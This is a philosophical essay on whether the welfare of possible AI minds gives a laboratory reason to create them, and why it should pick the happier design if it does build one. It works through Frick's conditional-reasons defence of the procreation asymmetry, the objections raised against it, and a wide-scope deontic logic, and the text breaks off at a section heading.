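# Conditional reasons and the welfare of created AI minds

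## Two judgments about creating AI minds that seem to conflict

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many. In its standard cases, a couple decides whether or when to have a child, and philosophers ask whether the possible child's welfare (how well its life would go for the child itself) gives the couple a reason to decide one way or the other. According to one family of answers, our reasons to benefit a being are conditional on that being's existence. Frick's Harvard dissertation, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014), develops this idea at length.

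The same issue arises for artificial minds, if there can be any whose lives go well or badly for them. Two judgments about such minds each look plausible on their own but are surprisingly hard to hold together: nobody has to create a happy AI mind, and anyone who does create one should choose the design with the higher welfare.

### The running example

Suppose a laboratory has three finished designs for an artificial mind and can build one or none. Bad would produce a mind with a lifetime welfare of −20, Modest a mind with 40, and Rich a mind with 90. A life with welfare above zero is worth living for the one who lives it, and a life below zero is not. The fourth option, None, is to build nothing. It has no welfare number, not even zero, because there would be nobody whose life could go well or badly.

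The example makes some large assumptions. An "AI mind" here is an artificial system that, for the sake of argument, has a life that can go well or badly for it. We also assume that the welfare of different designs can be measured on one scale, whether welfare consists in pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else. (Frick likewise takes no position on what makes a life go well.) The four options are otherwise alike. They cost the same, carry the same risks, and leave every existing person and machine equally well off. No real laboratory will ever face such a choice, but the assumption is needed because if Rich were also cheaper or more useful than Modest, we could learn nothing about the role of welfare from a preference for Rich.

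Different designs also yield different individuals, so the Modest mind would be a different individual from the Rich mind, not the Rich mind living a poorer life. Each design runs as a single copy, or instance, which counts as one mind.

Such choices are less far-fetched for makers of software than for parents. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that anyone with enough hardware could copy a digital mind quickly and exactly, and that designers could loosen the limits, such as boredom and tolerance, that evolution placed on human enjoyment. They call for advance planning about which kinds of digital minds to create. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, in their research agenda *Digital Minds*, list the norms for creating such minds among the questions that need more work. It is unsettled whether any current system has welfare. In September 2026, Suleyman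 (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, flatly denied that AI systems feel or experience anything. In November, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, called it "uncertain and contested" whether models have welfare interests of their own, while Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argued that the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to host consciousness. The example is compatible with each of these views about today's systems because it supposes a mind that has welfare.

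### The procreation asymmetry

Jan Narveson first discussed the asymmetry in 1967, and Jeff McMahan named it in 1981. In the version Frick defends, if a future person would foreseeably have a life not worth living, that fact by itself gives us a strong moral reason not to create them. But if their life would be worth living, that fact by itself gives us no moral reason to create them.

"Reason" here means a pro tanto reason, a consideration that counts for or against an act and that other considerations can outweigh. The words "by itself" limit the asymmetry to the reason that the new being's own good life might supply. A couple may have many other reasons to want a child, and a laboratory many other reasons to want a working system. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, quotes McMahan's original, weaker wording, which allowed that a good life might supply "only a relatively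 weak" reason. Frick defends the stronger claim that it supplies none.

Frick's claim is about people. It carries over to machines only if an AI mind's welfare matters morally in the way a person's does. If it does carry over, the laboratory has a strong reason not to build Bad, but no welfare-based reason to build Modest or Rich rather than build nothing.

Frick quotes the philosopher and economist John Broome, who argued against this intuition for almost fifteen years but admits that he still finds it compelling. Broome also notes that the intuition is deeply embedded in ordinary policy. When we judge the value of road safety, we count the people whose lives are saved but not the descendants they go on to have, whose combined welfare will usually be far greater than that of the people saved.

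Still, the asymmetry is odd. *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized* (Aaron 2022) starts with someone who already exists and whose life will be neutral overall unless we step in. We have a reason not to make that life bad, and most people agree that we also have a reason to make it good. Why should the good stop counting when the question is whether to create someone? Even if reasons against harming are generally stronger than reasons to benefit, that cannot explain why the benefit of a good life should count for so little, or nothing, when we would confer it by creating someone, because, as Frick observes, we often have weighty reasons to benefit existing people.

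Frick accepts McMahan's view that a life can be good for the one who lives it in a non-comparative sense, when the good in it outweighs the bad, even if there is no fact about how that individual would have fared otherwise. Modest would be good for the Modest mind in this sense. A defender of the asymmetry therefore can't argue that existence benefits no one because nonexistence would not have been worse for them, and has to explain why the goodness of that life gives the laboratory no reason to act.

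### The non-identity problem

The other judgment comes from a problem Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Frick's version, a woman has decided to have a child. Depending on when she conceives, she will have either X, who would be moderately happy, or Y, a different person, who would be very happy. She could easily have Y, with no extra sacrifice. Frick reports that almost everyone thinks she has a strong moral reason to have Y.

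It is hard to say what is wrong with having X. Having X is not bad for X, whose life is well worth living, and it is not worse for X than the alternative, in which X would never have existed. A different woman is already pregnant and can choose a simple procedure that has no downsides and would make her child very happy instead of moderately happy. If she declines, her choice is worse for her child. Yet the two women's reasons seem about equally strong. Parfit went further and held that there is no morally relevant difference between the cases if the effects are otherwise equal, though one can accept the judgment about X and Y without going that far.

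The choice between Modest and Rich is like the choice between X and Y. The pregnancy case would instead correspond to a mind already running, which the laboratory could either leave at a lifetime welfare of 40 or raise to 90 without turning it into someone else. Leaving it at 40 would be worse for that mind, whereas building Modest instead of Rich is worse for nobody. Building Modest still seems a poor choice if Rich costs the same.

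### How the two judgments collide

Put together, the judgments seem to generate a contradiction:

1. None and Modest are equally choiceworthy. The Modest mind's good life is no reason to build it, and nothing counts against building it.
2. None and Rich are equally choiceworthy, for the same reason.
3. If two options are each exactly as choiceworthy as None, they are exactly as choiceworthy as each other.
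4. So Modest and Rich are equally choiceworthy.
5. But a laboratory that is going to build one of the two should build Rich.

In symbols, let *v* assign each option a number for its choiceworthiness. No such *v* can satisfy all three of *v*(None) = *v*(Modest), *v*(None) = *v*(Rich) and *v*(Rich) > *v*(Modest).

The steps in this list contradict each other, but Aaron is explicit that the asymmetry and the preference for the happier life do not logically do so. The asymmetry is only the claim that a certain reason is absent. Step 1 follows only if we add that two options are equally good choices when there is no reason to choose one over the other. Some philosophers deny this and treat None and Modest as incomparable. Aaron's complaint is that a principle repeating both judgments is easy to write down but explains nothing, and we want a theory from which both would follow.

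An act can be optional even when there is a reason to do it, but this does not seem to resolve the conflict. Donating a kidney, for example, is presumably optional because of the sacrifice it requires of the donor. The running example involves no sacrifice, so if the Modest mind's 40 units of welfare were a reason to build it, there would be no reason against building it.

### Why the familiar theories lose one judgment

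Totalism, which total utilitarians hold, is the view that an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it, whoever has that welfare. It therefore easily handles the choice between designs, since Rich is better than Modest by 50. But None adds nothing to the sum, so Modest is better than None by 40. The reason to create the Modest mind is then exactly as strong as the reason to raise an existing mind's lifetime welfare by 40. Totalism also implies that a laboratory that builds nothing makes a mistake, and a larger one than a laboratory that builds Modest when it could have built Rich. It leads as well to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough additional lives barely worth living can outweigh a loss to a population in which everyone was very well off.

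Narrow person-affecting views have the opposite problem. They hold that an act is objectionable only if it is bad for, or worse for, some particular individual. Building Bad is bad for the Bad mind, while building nothing is bad for nobody, so None is permissible. These verdicts match the asymmetry. But building Modest instead of Rich is also permissible on these views, because it is not bad for the Modest mind and not worse for the Rich mind, which never exists.

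Frick works through some related proposals that restrict whose welfare counts, and finds that each comes to grief over the choice between X and Y. Presentism counts only those who exist at the time of the decision, so it cannot even object to creating a miserable being. Moral actualism counts those who actually exist at some time, past, present or future. Asymmetrical necessitarianism, which Ben Bradley has described without endorsing, counts everyone's negative welfare but counts positive welfare only for those who will exist whatever we do. Applied to the laboratory's options, with existing beings left unaffected, the theories give these results:

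| | Bad or None | Modest or None | Modest or Rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive judgment | Reason against Bad | No reason to build | Reason to prefer Rich |
| Totalism | Reason against Bad | Reason to build | Reason to prefer Rich |
| Presentism | No reason either way | No reason to build | No reason either way |
| Moral actualism | Reason against Bad | No reason to build | No reason to prefer Rich |
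| Asymmetrical necessitarianism | Reason against Bad | No reason to build | No reason either way |

Actualism has another defect, which Frick illustrates with a case where someone must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Creating J seems clearly the lesser evil. But under actualism, if J comes to exist, only J's suffering counts, so creating K would have been right, and if K comes to exist, creating J would have been right. Either choice becomes wrong once the agent makes it, so the theory cannot guide the agent beforehand.

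### How many people share the asymmetry

These attempts to defend the asymmetry make sense only if it is worth defending, and the usual reason for defending it is that people find it obvious. Spears, an economist, tested whether they do. In the autumn of 2014 he recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and described a happy couple with two children who were undecided about having a third. Respondents considered seven possible facts in random order, including that the child would be good at sports, that it would have an especially happy life, and that it would have an especially unhappy life not worth living. They said whether each fact counted morally for having the child, counted against it, or was irrelevant. A follow-up with different respondents asked only about the happy and unhappy lives and used a nine-point scale.

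In the first study, 74.1% of the 232 respondents said that a happy life counted in favour and an unhappy one against, while 12.5% gave the answers that fit the asymmetry. Among the 186 respondents in the follow-up, the shares were 74.7% and 15.1%.

Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that the questionnaire could not isolate the intuition. The question did not rule out that a happy child may bring joy to its parents and siblings. The couple was also hesitating, presumably over risks such as illness, and news that the child would be happy removes such worries. The news is then relevant even if happiness is not a reason to create anyone. A good life might also merely offset the bad things in it, so that they no longer count against having the child. Respondents with either thought in mind had no suitable answer to choose, and Aaron expects that many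 chose "in favour". He adds that the survey did not separate out religious reasons for having children.

Spears had anticipated part of this. In a later study, he told some respondents that everyone except the new baby would be just as well off either way, and their answers did not change. But that study used a different design, which graded quality of life from 0 to 10. By Aaron's reading of the graphs, at most about 47% of respondents overall said that even the best life counted in favour, well short of three-quarters. The rest do not necessarily accept the asymmetry. The study compared different respondents who had read about different levels, so it cannot show how many individuals hold both halves of the view.

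In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) concedes that no questionnaire is perfect and that the true proportion almost certainly differs from every figure in his paper. But he asks whether a judgment that takes so much philosophical care to isolate can be a pre-theoretical intuition. He also notes a result that Aaron did not address, that people who did better on a short test of tricky arithmetic, a standard measure of reflective thinking, were more likely to reject the asymmetry.

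Other evidence points the same way. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants in all, on how people judge populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. In the two experiments on creating new people, participants thought it good to add happy people and bad to add unhappy ones. There is some reason not to rely too heavily on such answers, because participants also preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare, a judgment that few philosophers would defend. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praised the methods but thought some of the results seemed contradictory. In comments for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, he expressed only weak confidence that people lack the asymmetry intuition. He expects people's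 answers to depend on which populations they are asked to compare. If he is right, people might judge Modest differently when the only alternative is None than when Rich is also available.

So not everyone accepts the asymmetry, and we cannot defend a theory that preserves it by appealing to what everybody already believes. Spears's main questionnaire did not ask about a choice between two possible children, so its results do not bear on the preference for Rich over Modest. People who hold both judgments, about children or about machines, still need to know whether the two are consistent.

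On the answer examined here, the laboratory's reasons to give a mind a good life apply only if it creates a mind, so they do not favour building Modest or Rich over None. If it builds one of the two, the same reasons favour Rich, because the mind Rich would create would have a better life than the mind Modest would create.

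## Why reasons to benefit might depend on existence

Most of the theories that failed over Modest and Rich tried to improve on totalism by narrowing the group whose welfare counts, for example to those alive now or those who will actually exist. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, thinks this doesn't fix totalists' mistake about how welfare matters, which is to hold that we have an unconditional reason to bring about any possible good life. He proposes instead that our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existence, and describes this view as a middle way between totalism and narrow person-affecting views.

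### Promoting welfare and caring about its bearer

A moral theory is teleological, in Frick's sense, if it treats promotion as the only fitting response to anything good. To promote something is to bring about as much of it as possible. The philosopher G. E. Moore came close to defining the good as what ought to exist for its own sake. Reasons to promote are state-regarding, which means they are reasons to bring about a state of affairs because it would be valuable.

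If we should promote welfare, it makes no deep difference whether we raise the welfare of someone who already exists or create someone new who has some. Frick calls this the Transfer Thesis: if there is a reason to increase the extent to which existing individuals have a value such as welfare, there is also a reason to increase it by creating new individuals who have it. Anyone who thinks machines can have welfare will presumably see a reason to raise a running mind's lifetime welfare from 40 to 90. By the Transfer Thesis, the laboratory then also has a reason to build Modest.

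Frick rejects the thesis partly because it gives strange results for other values. We have reason to treat one another justly, but he thinks it would be absurd to create people only so that they could treat one another justly. If the thesis were true, the demands of justice would also never end, since even a perfectly just society could add members and so contain more justice.

Aaron doubts that justice is a good comparison. Perhaps injustice is bad but just treatment is merely neutral, leaving nothing to promote, whereas a good life is plainly good for the one who lives it. Utilitarians, who often think that justice matters only because of welfare, have another reply. If justice is just a means to welfare, it has no value of its own to promote. If it is part of what makes a life good, the example restates the claim that good lives are no reason to create people, which utilitarians already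 deny. Aaron seems right to doubt the comparison. The example shows at most that the Transfer Thesis fails for some values, and leaves open whether welfare is one of them.

Frick also objects to theories that recognise only promotion. We can promote happiness, or bears in general, but it is hard to see what "promoting" Baloo the bear would mean. Such theories therefore have no place for the attitudes we take to particular individuals, such as love or respect, and treat individuals as interchangeable containers for welfare. It is easy to imagine a laboratory acting on such a theory by deleting a running software mind and starting another whose life exactly made up for the loss, so that total welfare stayed the same.

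According to Frick, welfare matters because individuals matter, not the other way around. He concludes that our reasons to benefit people are bearer-regarding, meaning that they come from the particular individuals who would have the welfare.

### The argument from mattering

Frick separates two senses of "matter". It can matter that something is the case, meaning that we have reason to make it so or to care whether it is so. An individual can also matter, meaning that we have reason to act and feel in certain ways out of consideration for that individual's interests, rights and claims. His argument links the two senses. He gives it for people, but with the Rich mind in place of a person it goes like this:

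1. It matters whether an individual has welfare only if, and because, that individual matters.
2. An individual matters only if, and because, it has moral status, and it has moral status because of certain of its properties.
3. An individual has properties in an outcome only if it exists in that outcome.
4. So the fact that the Rich mind is not happy in some outcome is of moral concern only if the Rich mind exists in that outcome.
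5. In None, the Rich mind does not exist, so its missing happiness is of no moral concern.
6. If its good life were a reason to build it, a failure to build it would be of moral concern.
7. So its good life is no reason to build it.

Adapting a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, Frick concludes that it is regrettable when a person lacks happiness, but not when there is no person to be happy. He can still grant that a good life would benefit the Rich mind. On his account, there is a reason to benefit someone only if they exist. The mind already running at 40 exists, so the laboratory can have a strong reason to improve its life without having any reason to create another like it.

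Frick means existence at some time, not necessarily now. If this applies to software, a mind that ran last year and is now in storage exists in every outcome the laboratory can still bring about, and its welfare may well be a reason to start it up again. This reasoning does not extend to a design that nobody has ever run. Its file exists in None, but the file is not the mind and has no life that could go well.

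### Can a utilitarian value individuals separately?

Frick uses the first premise against totalists, but a utilitarian can accept something very close to it. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell imagines two utilitarians who find Bob in agony. One wants to relieve his pain only to reduce the amount of pain in the world. The other wants to relieve it because it is bad for Bob. If both came to believe that some pain was good for him, only the second would lose interest in removing it. Chappell defends the second, welfarist kind of utilitarianism, in which happiness is good because it is good for the individual who has it.

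Chappell also answers the complaint about containers. In his example, Connie the Consequentialist has enough antivenom for only one of two poison victims, and she is as indifferent between them as between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. He agrees that her indifference is a moral failing, which he traces to token-monistic utilitarianism, the belief that only the total has value in itself. But a utilitarian can be a token-pluralist and give separate value to each individual's interests. A token-pluralist in Connie's position would be torn, because each victim would give her a separate, equally strong reason to help.

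On this basis, Chappell accuses Frick of conflating two distinctions. Frick sometimes uses "state-regarding reason" to mean a reason to bring valuable things into existence, and sometimes to mean a reason that puts the value of the whole ahead of the value of the individuals in it. The complaint about interchangeable containers applies only to the second kind of reason. A token-pluralist can hold that the Rich mind's life would matter for that mind's own sake, and that this is a reason to create it.

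Frick discusses a view like this, which Parfit called the Wide Total Principle. It says that we should produce the greatest sum of benefits to people, including the benefit of being brought into existence with a good life. Frick grants that it avoids some of totalism's problems, but rejects it because he thinks reasons to benefit people depend on their existence. So Chappell's charge doesn't refute the argument from mattering, but it does take away much of its appeal. One can dislike treating individuals as containers, and agree that welfare matters because individuals do, without accepting the procreation asymmetry. Frick still has to show that an individual who matters cannot be a source of reasons to create that individual.

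### What an AI mind needs in order to matter

The second premise doesn't specify which properties give an individual moral status. Frick thinks people have it because they have a good of their own and can have reasons and choose ends, but he adds that the argument doesn't depend on this view. Humans usually have all of these properties, but a machine might have only some of them.

An AI mind has a good of its own by definition, but it might be unable to reason about its ends. A machine that could only enjoy and suffer would fail Frick's test for persons. Most of us think an animal's suffering matters, and anyone who thinks the same of this machine's suffering will want a broader account of moral status. The argument from mattering works just as well with that broader account.

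The opposite case is a machine that reasons about its ends but feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that such a machine could in principle be a person. They start from John Rawls's political account of a person as someone with two moral powers: a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. They don't think current AI systems have these powers, and expect that developers would have to design for them deliberately. The powers also require persistence, because people exercise them over a whole life. A language model instance that ran for a few minutes could perhaps be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

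However, Frick's argument requires welfare as well as moral status. If an artificial person had claims on us but no welfare, we might owe it fair treatment, but it could not be happy or unhappy. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, discusses whether a system without subjective experience could have welfare. It lists several things that might give such a system welfare, including desires and "robust agency", the pursuit of goals using capacities such as reflection and rational self-assessment. Whether any of these would be enough is disputed.

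The welfare must also belong to an individual. Mogensen and colleagues include this requirement by defining a digital mind as a conscious individual. If a computer somehow contained pleasure that belonged to nobody, Frick's first premise would give us no reason to care about it. The running example already assumes such individuals, and we can suppose they would have whatever else moral status requires.

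### Actual existence and existence in an outcome

The claim that a reason depends on an individual's existence could mean two things. The reason might require that the individual actually exists at some time, or only that the individual exists in the outcome we are judging, whether or not that outcome comes about.

If actual existence is what counts, the result is moral actualism, which has the same problem with the choice between Bad and None as it had with J and K. If the laboratory builds Bad, there is an actual mind whose life is miserable, so actualism implies that the laboratory acted wrongly. But if the laboratory builds nothing, no such mind ever exists, so building Bad would not have been wrong. Frick objects that whether an act is wrong should not depend on whether anyone does it.

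Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, states the problem formally. Let *C*(*a*) be the set of options that are permissible if the agent chooses *a*. There is normative variance when *C*(*a*) and *C*(*b*) differ for some options *a* and *b*. Spencer examines a version called strong actualism, which assumes that a happy life is better for the one who lives it than never existing, and that a miserable life is worse. Applied to the laboratory, its principles give these results:

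| What the laboratory does | What was permissible |
|---|---|
| Builds Bad, could have built nothing | Only building nothing |
| Builds nothing, could have built Bad | Either option |
| Builds Rich, could have built nothing | Only building Rich |
| Builds nothing, could have built Rich | Either option |
| Builds Modest, could have built Rich | Only building Modest |
| Builds Rich, could have built Modest | Only building Rich |

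Spencer rejects the verdicts about Bad, which make building it permissible only as long as the laboratory doesn't do so. He calls this elusive permission and thinks it is impossible. But he accepts the verdicts about Rich and None. If we create someone happy, it is fitting to look back with gladness and see no other option as choiceworthy, while if we create nobody, both options still look acceptable. His theory, stable actualism, rules out elusive permission but keeps this more benign kind of variance.

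So variance need not refute every form of actualism. The last two rows are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to keep both judgments. If the laboratory builds Modest, it does the only thing it was permitted to do, because the Modest mind is then actual and the Rich mind is not. Neither option is elusively permissible in this choice, so Spencer's repair appears not to change the verdicts. In *The Parent Trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) argue that theories on which an act's status depends on the agent's choice do not even imply the asymmetry.

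Frick's condition therefore has to be that the individual exists in the outcome being evaluated. In an endnote to the 2020 article, he distinguishes reasons *against* a world from the reasons we have *in* a world, where a world is a complete way things could go. There can be a reason against a world on someone's behalf only if that individual exists in it, but we can have that reason in a different world where the individual never exists. So the laboratory that builds nothing still had a reason against Bad, on behalf of the mind that would have existed if it had built Bad. There is no reason against None on behalf of the Rich mind, because that mind doesn't exist in None.

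The third premise, that individuals have properties only where they exist, is fairly safe. Spencer mentions one dissenting view, held by Timothy Williamson among others, that everything that exists does so necessarily. If that view is right, we would have to replace "exists" with something like "is concrete", but this seems to be only a change of wording. The step from the third premise to the fourth is less secure. Spencer argues that a world in which an actual miserable person never exists may serve that person's interests better, even though nobody in that world has those interests. If so, the interests an individual has in one outcome can bear on how we should judge another outcome in which the individual doesn't exist. Frick's endnote already allows something similar for reasons, and his critics have used this against him.

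### The mirrored argument about misery

Chappell repeats Frick's reasoning with misery in place of happiness. Suppose we are concerned about someone's misery because of that individual, not because a state of affairs is bad. Then in a world without the individual, we have no reason to be pleased that the misery is absent. In None, the laboratory has nobody for whose sake it could welcome the absence of the Bad mind's suffering. By the same reasoning as in the argument about Rich, the Bad mind's suffering is therefore no reason to avoid building it. Frick would reject that conclusion, as a totalist would, so he needs a relevant difference between the two arguments.

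The distinction between reasons in a world and reasons against a world does not by itself explain why reasons to benefit would depend on existence. The reason against Bad requires the Bad mind to exist in the outcome where the laboratory builds it, which it does. But the Rich mind also exists, and has an excellent life, in the outcome where the laboratory builds it. Chappell asks why the laboratory can't have a reason in favour of Rich if it can have a reason against Bad on behalf of a being that never comes to exist. Frick's condition covers reasons against worlds, but he gives no argument that an individual's good life cannot be a reason in favour of one.

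Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, raise a closely related objection. They argue that Frick can explain the asymmetry only by relying on a further, unexplained asymmetry that amounts to the original one. An earlier version, in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), sets out the reasoning in detail. Frick claims that reasons to confer welfare are bearer-regarding and *therefore* conditional on the bearer's existence. Yet the reason not to create a miserable being is also bearer-regarding, and it must hold even if the being never exists, or Frick would return to actualism. So a reason can be bearer-regarding without being conditional on the bearer's actual existence. Frick therefore needs to explain why reasons to confer welfare are conditional when reasons to avoid creating misery are not, and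 Bykvist and Campbell find no such explanation in his work.

Aaron reaches a similar result by asking what it means to act for someone's sake. In a thin sense, it means only that we act because of what is good or bad for someone, rather than for the universe. We can then avoid creating a miserable person for that person's sake, but as McMahan pointed out to Aaron in correspondence, we can also create a happy person for that person's sake. In a thicker sense, acting for someone's sake requires that the person already exists, as when we help a friend. In that sense, we can neither create a happy person nor avoid creating a miserable one for that person's sake.

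Frick's distinction answers the objection that his view collapses into actualism, because the laboratory has a reason against Bad whatever it does. It does not answer the charge that he has restated the asymmetry, because that charge is about which reasons he recognises, not about the outcomes in which the individual has to exist for them to apply.

His best defence is probably the sixth premise, that a failure to act on a real reason must be of moral concern. If the laboratory builds Bad, there is a mind for whose sake we can regret the choice, but if it builds nothing, there is no such mind, however good the Rich mind's life would have been. If every welfare-based reason is a reason to avoid giving someone grounds for this kind of complaint, the asymmetry follows from a principle that does not refer to creating anyone.

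Our treatment of existing beings provides little evidence for the principle. A running mind left at 40 when the laboratory could have raised it to 90 has grounds for complaint and has also missed out on something good, so the reason to help it fits both Frick's view and his opponents'. The two views differ only when the choice settles whether the individual will exist, and there the main evidence for the principle is the asymmetry itself, which is weak support for anyone who doesn't already share the intuition. A totalist can also deny that regret has to be for the sake of someone who exists in the outcome we regret. Nor does the principle help explain the preference for Rich over Modest, since the Modest mind would have no complaint about being built.

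Much of Frick's theory depends on the argument from mattering. He explains both halves of the asymmetry with what he calls normative standards. We have reason not to fail these standards, but no reason to bring them into play just so that we can meet them. He admits that the standards are asymmetrical, and that relying on them would beg the question unless he first argued independently that we have no reason to create someone just because their life would be good. Bykvist and Campbell reply that the argument from mattering does not provide that independent support, so the appeal to standards still begs the question.

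## Wide-scope and narrow-scope conditional reasons

If our reasons to benefit a being are conditional on its existence, it still matters where the condition belongs. It could be a condition on having the reason, or it could be part of what we have a reason to do. Frick separates these because he wants to restate his normative standards as conditional reasons, which philosophers already know from other debates, and he thinks only one kind will work:

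- Narrow scope: If I do *p*, I have a reason to do *q*.
- Wide scope: I have a reason to make it true that, if I do *p*, I do *q*.

If I do *p*, I acquire a narrow-scope reason to do *q*. I have a wide-scope reason whether or not I do *p*, and can comply with it by doing *q* or by not doing *p*.

Frick's principle for creating people is the Threshold Requirement. With "being" in place of "person", its two versions are:

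- Narrow: If I create a being, I have a moral reason to make its life at least worth living.
- Wide: I have a moral reason to make it true that, if I create a being, its life is at least worth living.

The difference between the wide-scope and narrow-scope versions matters a great deal for Bad. It hardly matters for a mind that already exists and whose life could still go either way, since on both versions its makers should see that its life goes well.

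### Two problems with the narrow version

Some lives cannot be made worth living. Frick's example is a child with a severe congenital illness such as Tay-Sachs disease, whose suffering nobody can relieve or make up for. Suppose that Bad is like this, so that nothing the laboratory does after building it could raise its lifetime welfare above −20. On the narrow-scope version, a laboratory that builds Bad has a reason to make that mind's life worth living, which is impossible. Some philosophers think we can only have reasons to do what we are able to do. The wide-scope version avoids this problem because it only gives the laboratory a reason not to both build the mind and fail to give it a life worth living. The laboratory can satisfy this by building nothing. Frick doesn't put much weight on this point, since he is undecided about whether reasons require ability.

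He regards a second problem as decisive. On the narrow version, the laboratory has a reason concerning the Bad mind's welfare only if it builds that mind, so the reason can't count against building it. Moral actualism has a similar defect.

One could try to rescue the narrow version by adding a principle that Aaron considers, on which we have a reason not to create reasons that we would fail to act on, but no reason to create reasons that we would act on. He points out that this principle needs its own justification. It also doesn't help with Bad if reasons require ability. The laboratory couldn't have a reason to do the impossible, so building Bad wouldn't create a reason that the laboratory would fail to act on. We would then have no reason either to create happy beings or to avoid creating hopelessly miserable ones.

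### Why wide-scope reasons resist detachment

The wide version has its own difficulty. The Threshold Requirement is conditional, but according to the first half of the asymmetry, there is an unconditional reason not to build Bad, so we need a way to get from the conditional requirement to the unconditional reason. Inferring an unconditional reason from a conditional one and a further fact is called detachment. Detachment is easy with narrow scope. Suppose that if I do *p*, then I have a reason to do *q*. If I do *p*, it follows that I have a reason to do *q*.

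With wide scope, the same inference normally fails. Frick compares "reason" to "necessarily". Necessarily, if there is water in a glass, there is something in the glass. But if there is water in a glass, it doesn't follow that there is necessarily something in it, because the glass could have been empty.

In other debates, philosophers have adopted wide-scope principles because such principles don't allow detachment. Suppose a burglar intends to rob a house and can't get in without a crowbar. It would be strange if his intention gave him a reason to get a crowbar. On a wide-scope account, he has a reason to make it true that, if he intends to rob the house and needs a crowbar to do it, he gets one. He can comply by giving up the robbery, so we can't infer that he has a reason to get the crowbar.

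Frick therefore needs a rule that permits detachment in the case of Bad but not in the case of the burglar. He adapts one from a 1975 article by Patricia Greenspan. DeCew (1978), in *The Problem of Conditional Obligation*, explains Greenspan's idea with a parking ticket. Suppose I ought to see to it that, if I get a ticket next month, I pay the fine. Even if I will get a ticket, it seems wrong to conclude now that I ought to pay a fine, because I can still avoid the ticket. For Greenspan, the obligation to pay arises only when the ticket is "unalterable", meaning that I can no longer avoid it.

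A fact about an event can become unalterable before the event happens. In another of DeCew's examples, Smith ought to turn up for work on Monday if he accepts a job by Friday. Once he has posted a letter of acceptance and cannot stop it, he ought to turn up, even while the letter is still in the post.

Loewer and Belzer's *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (1983) gives independent support for the idea that what we ought to do depends on what is still open. It discusses a puzzle due to Roderick Chisholm. Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother, and if she buys it, she ought to phone to say she is coming. If she doesn't buy it, she ought not to phone. She doesn't buy it, so we seem able to infer both that she ought to phone and that she ought not to. Loewer and Belzer reply that she ought to phone as long as she can still visit, and ought not to once it is settled that she won't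 go.

### Greenspan's operator and Frick's two rules

Let R(*x*) mean that the agent has a reason to make *x* true, and let U(*x*) mean that *x* is true and the agent can't alter this at the time of action. The arrow stands for "if … then" and ¬ for "not". Frick's rules are:

- Rule 1: From R(*p* → *q*) and U(*p*), infer R(*q*).
- Rule 2: From R(*p* → *q*) and U(¬*q*), infer R(¬*p*).

An agent can comply with a wide-scope reason by making *p* false or by making *q* true. If it is too late to make *p* false, the agent has to make *q* true, which gives Rule 1. If it is impossible to make *q* true, the agent has to make *p* false, which gives Rule 2. Rule 2 is Rule 1 applied to the contrapositive, because "if *p*, then *q*" is logically equivalent to "if not *q*, then not *p*".

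Frick argues that Rule 1 gives the burglar no reason to get a crowbar. As long as the burglar can still choose whether to get one, he can also give up the robbery, so his intention is never unalterable at the relevant time. This may not be true of every agent. A severe addict might be unable to give up an end while still having some choice about the means, and an artificial agent with permanently fixed goals would be an even clearer case. But such cases are only a limited problem for Frick, because he doesn't accept the wide-scope account of means and ends.

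DeCew has a different objection to Greenspan's version of Rule 1. Someone who charges a $10 shirt to a store account ought to pay the store $10. Once he has charged the shirt, that fact is unalterable, so the rule implies an overriding obligation to pay. But if he returns the shirt, he no longer has to pay. Frick's rules avoid some of this problem because they yield only pro tanto reasons, but returning the shirt seems to cancel the reason to pay, not outweigh it. The objection is probably less serious for created minds, because it is hard to think of anything a laboratory could do after building a mind that would cancel its reason to give that mind a life worth living.

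### Deriving the verdicts on Bad and Rich

The rules give different results for different designs, so it helps to apply the requirement to one design at a time. Let *b* be "the laboratory builds this mind" and *w* be "the laboratory gives this mind a life worth living". For Bad, the derivation goes:

1. R(*b* → *w*), by the Threshold Requirement.
2. U(¬*w*). If the laboratory builds Bad, the mind's welfare will be −20 whatever else happens, and if it doesn't, the mind will have no life at all. Either way, *w* is false.
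3. R(¬*b*), from 1 and 2 by Rule 2.

So the laboratory has a reason not to build Bad, whether or not it goes on to build it. Rule 2 applies only to unavoidable misery, but as Aaron notes, one might expect the asymmetry to also cover misery that a creator merely foresees.

For Rich, when the alternative is None:

1. R(*b* → *w*), by the Threshold Requirement.
2. Not U(*b*), because the laboratory hasn't yet decided and can still build nothing. Rule 1 doesn't apply.
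3. Not U(¬*w*), because the laboratory can make *w* true by building Rich. Rule 2 doesn't apply.
4. So neither rule yields a reason for or against *b*.

If the laboratory had already created a mind whose welfare still depended on how people treated it, *b* would be unalterable and Rule 1 would yield R(*w*), an unconditional reason to give that mind a life worth living. In the running example, the choice of design determines the mind's welfare, so the laboratory could do little to act on this reason after creating the mind.

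The Threshold Requirement gives the same result for Modest as for Rich, so it provides the laboratory with no reason to prefer Rich. Frick adds the Selection Requirement to supply that reason.

### Neutral lives

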